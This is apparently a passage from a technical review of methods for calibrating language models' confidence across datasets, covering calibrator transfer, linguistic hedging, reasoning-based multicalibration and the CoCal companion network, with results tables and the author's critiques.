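Calibrators fitted on the easier problems improved calibration on the harder ones in all four cases. Fitting on the harder problems made calibration on the easier ones worse in every case except Qwen's temperature. Calibrators fitted on the test dataset's own calibration split gave an ECE between 1.9% and 13.1%.

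Ma and colleagues describe the transfer as strongly asymmetric, but most of the asymmetry lies in the starting errors. Let $b$ be a domain's bias, the average confidence minus the accuracy. Suppose a calibrator simply subtracts the source bias $b_s$ from every confidence. The target's bias then changes from $b_t$ to $b_t - b_s$. For an overconfident target, this is an improvement only if

$$0 < b_s < 2b_t$$

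Moving a calibrator reduces error only if the model's bias on the source domain is in the same direction as its bias on the target and less than twice as large. Llama's bias is about 17 points on GSM8K and 62 on GSMHard, so moving a calibrator in either direction should leave an error of about 46 points. That is better than the original 62 on GSMHard but far worse than the original 17 on GSM8K. The measured errors with isotonic calibration roughly fit this rule, at 41.3% on GSMHard and 35.5% on GSM8K. The error was lower on GSM8K even though the transfer hurt there.

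Moving a temperature between models can fail even worse. Qwen's temperature for GSM8K was 3.90, against 1.82 for Llama. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose from 16.6% to 82.4%. That equals Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have dropped to almost zero. Confidence can fall this low because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, and a high temperature spreads the probability over a huge number of wrong tokens. In a multiple-choice task with four options, the model's confidence in its top choice can't go below 25%.

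### Shared bias and confidence expressed in words

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, calibrate the language in which a model expresses doubt. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the confidence of an answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement between 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct that confidence with Platt scaling.
3. Look up hedging phrases, such as "probably", that convey the corrected confidence.
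4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

Three language models, used in place of human readers, estimate how confident the rewritten answer sounds. The datasets are MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The team fitted the calibrator on the first 30% of one dataset and tested it on the last 70% of each of the three, using five answering models. The table shows the average percentage reduction in ECE, so higher is better.

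| Source of confidence | Tested on | Fitted on MMLU | Fitted on SQuAD 2.0 | Fitted on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | SQuAD 2.0 | 20.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Wording | TruthfulQA | 12.2 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Token probability | SQuAD 2.0 | 38.5 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Token probability | TruthfulQA | 37.5 | 61.4 | 42.3 |
| Agreement between answers | SQuAD 2.0 | 30.8 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| Agreement between answers | TruthfulQA | 33.7 | 49.8 | 45.0 |

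The models were overconfident on all three datasets, and a calibrator fitted on one dataset helped on another in every case. Yeh and colleagues found that a transferred calibrator came closest to matching one fitted on the target dataset when the two datasets had similar biases. For example, confidence based on agreement between answers was too high by 33 points on both SQuAD and TruthfulQA, but by only 18 on MMLU.

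In three of the six rows, a calibrator fitted on another dataset did better than the one fitted on the target dataset. The team attributes this to weak bias in the target dataset, from which a calibrator can learn little, whereas one fitted on a dataset with a stronger bias in the same direction learns a stronger correction. But the target datasets in those three rows had biases of 23 to 33 points, which are not weak.

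MMLU would be a better test, because its biases are smaller. Calibrators fitted on TruthfulQA seem to have ended with a higher ECE there than calibrators fitted on MMLU itself, at about 0.13 compared with 0.10 to 0.11. They cut ECE by a larger percentage, 60% against 47% for token probability and 62% against 50% for agreement between answers, but the published changes imply that they started from an ECE of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the MMLU calibrators.

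A better explanation for the table is that the corrections were generally too weak by the time they reached the reader. In every row, the reduction was larger when the source dataset was more overconfident, except that SQuAD and TruthfulQA tied on agreement between answers. Even with calibrators fitted on TruthfulQA itself, ECE on that dataset was still 0.20 to 0.22 after rewriting. If the rewritten answers still sound too confident, a calibrator from a more overconfident dataset can partly compensate by overcorrecting.

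None of these datasets tests a reversal of bias, the problem that probably hurt EfficientNet-b1 on severely corrupted images.

### Groups based on reasoning instead of topic

A calibrator that uses only one score gives the same confidence to any two answers with the same score. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) also uses the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The paper builds a separate predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers are right and applies multicalibration to that predictor.

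The initial score compares the probabilities Qwen assigns to "True" and "False" when asked whether its answer is correct. There are two kinds of groups. Topic groups come from clustering numerical representations of the questions, which gives 27 to 42 topics per dataset. Reasoning groups come from ten yes-or-no questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats two answers as plausible or corrects an earlier claim. A second language model, Gemma 4 31B, answers these ten without being given the original question or the correct answer.

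The calibration algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For every group and every score level $v$, find the share $u$ of answers that are right.
2. Compute how much the Brier score would fall if $u$ replaced $v$ for those answers. This is $P(\text{group and score } v)\,(v-u)^2$.
3. Make the replacement with the largest benefit.
4. Stop when the calibration error in every group is small enough.

For example, suppose 5% of answers express uncertainty and have a score of 0.9, but only 60% of them are right. Changing their score to 0.6 lowers the Brier score over all answers by $0.05 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0045$.

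Grouping answers by their reasoning can reveal calibration errors that cancel out within a topic. Among answers on computer security with a calibrated confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But answers whose reasoning treated several options as plausible were right only 50% of the time, while the others were right 91% of the time.

The next table gives Brier scores when the predictor is fitted and tested on the same benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short factual questions.

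| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU, the initial score contains little information. Qwen answers 83% of questions correctly, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.83 would produce a Brier score of 0.139, almost the same as calibration with one group. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowers the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. Reasoning groups alone do better than topic groups alone on three benchmarks, but on PopQA they leave larger calibration errors within topics.

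### All twelve transfers

Fedorova and colleagues then fitted each predictor on one benchmark and tested it unchanged on the other three. They assigned each new question to the source benchmark's topics and answered the same ten questions about the reasoning.

| Fitted on → tested on | None | One group | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
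| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
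| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

Averaged over the twelve transfers, the Brier score is 0.317 without calibration, 0.304 with one group, 0.290 with topics, 0.191 with reasoning, and 0.198 with both topics and reasoning. Compared with no calibration, using one group makes five transfers worse and using reasoning makes one worse.

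Topics help on the benchmark where the predictor was fitted, but the predictor that combines topics with reasoning does worse than reasoning alone in eleven of twelve transfers to other benchmarks. A trivia question has to be assigned to one of MMLU's exam topics even if none fits, whereas "Does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same thing on every benchmark. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues found that adding a representation of each question's content to CalibFormer raised its error on new tasks.

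The failures mostly involve PopQA, where Qwen is right only 21% of the time. A baseline for judging how serious they are is a constant confidence equal to the target's accuracy, which a user could estimate from a modest number of labels. This baseline has Brier scores of 0.139 on MMLU, 0.186 on MMLU-Pro, 0.236 on TriviaQA and 0.166 on PopQA. Calibration by reasoning does better in eight of twelve transfers. All four exceptions have PopQA as source or target, so even reasoning groups do not carry over well when accuracy changes this much.

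Part of the advantage comes from extra information, since a model with 31 billion parameters has processed the reasoning. In tests without transfer, when the smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, reasoning groups alone did about as well as topics on three benchmarks and worse on PopQA. The study does not include an ordinary regression on the initial score and the ten answers, the control that would show whether multicalibration itself adds anything. It also does not pool three benchmarks and test on the fourth, so it does not show how much several source domains would help.

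### Learning from a model's earlier mistakes

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, which gets variety from a different source, the answers a language model gives during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model answers thousands of questions, and a program checks each answer. CoCal saves these answers and uses them to train a separate four-layer network, the companion, to predict whether an answer is right.

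The companion receives the language model's final-layer features, both for the last token and averaged over the whole answer. It trains on the saved answers in the order the model produced them, minimising the squared error between its confidence and the result of the check. The language model's own training doesn't change.

The most informative comparison is between CoCal and a companion trained after the model is finished. This companion uses the same network design, questions and number of answers per question, but all its answers come from the finished model. Any advantage for CoCal should therefore come mainly from training on answers from earlier stages, when the model made more mistakes. In effect, each stage is a domain with its own accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found that mistakes are valuable for calibration. Their calibrators needed fewer labels on GSMHard than on GSM8K because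 a random sample of hard problems contains more confident errors.

CoCal had an average ECE of 9.6% and an AUROC of 0.896 with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems. Two methods that train the language model itself to report its confidence had ECEs of 10.5% and 13.9%, and their models were also 9.9 and 5.0 points less accurate at mathematics. When Ni and colleagues applied the companion to five sets of factual questions without retraining it, its lead grew over both methods and over the companion trained afterwards.

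This move is harder than the one from GSM8K to GSMHard because the subject changes as well as the difficulty. A wider lead does not by itself mean good calibration, since the lead can grow when the other methods get worse faster. The comparison also leaves out a single temperature fitted on the same mathematics answers, so it doesn't show how much the companion's features add beyond a simple correction of the model's token probabilities.
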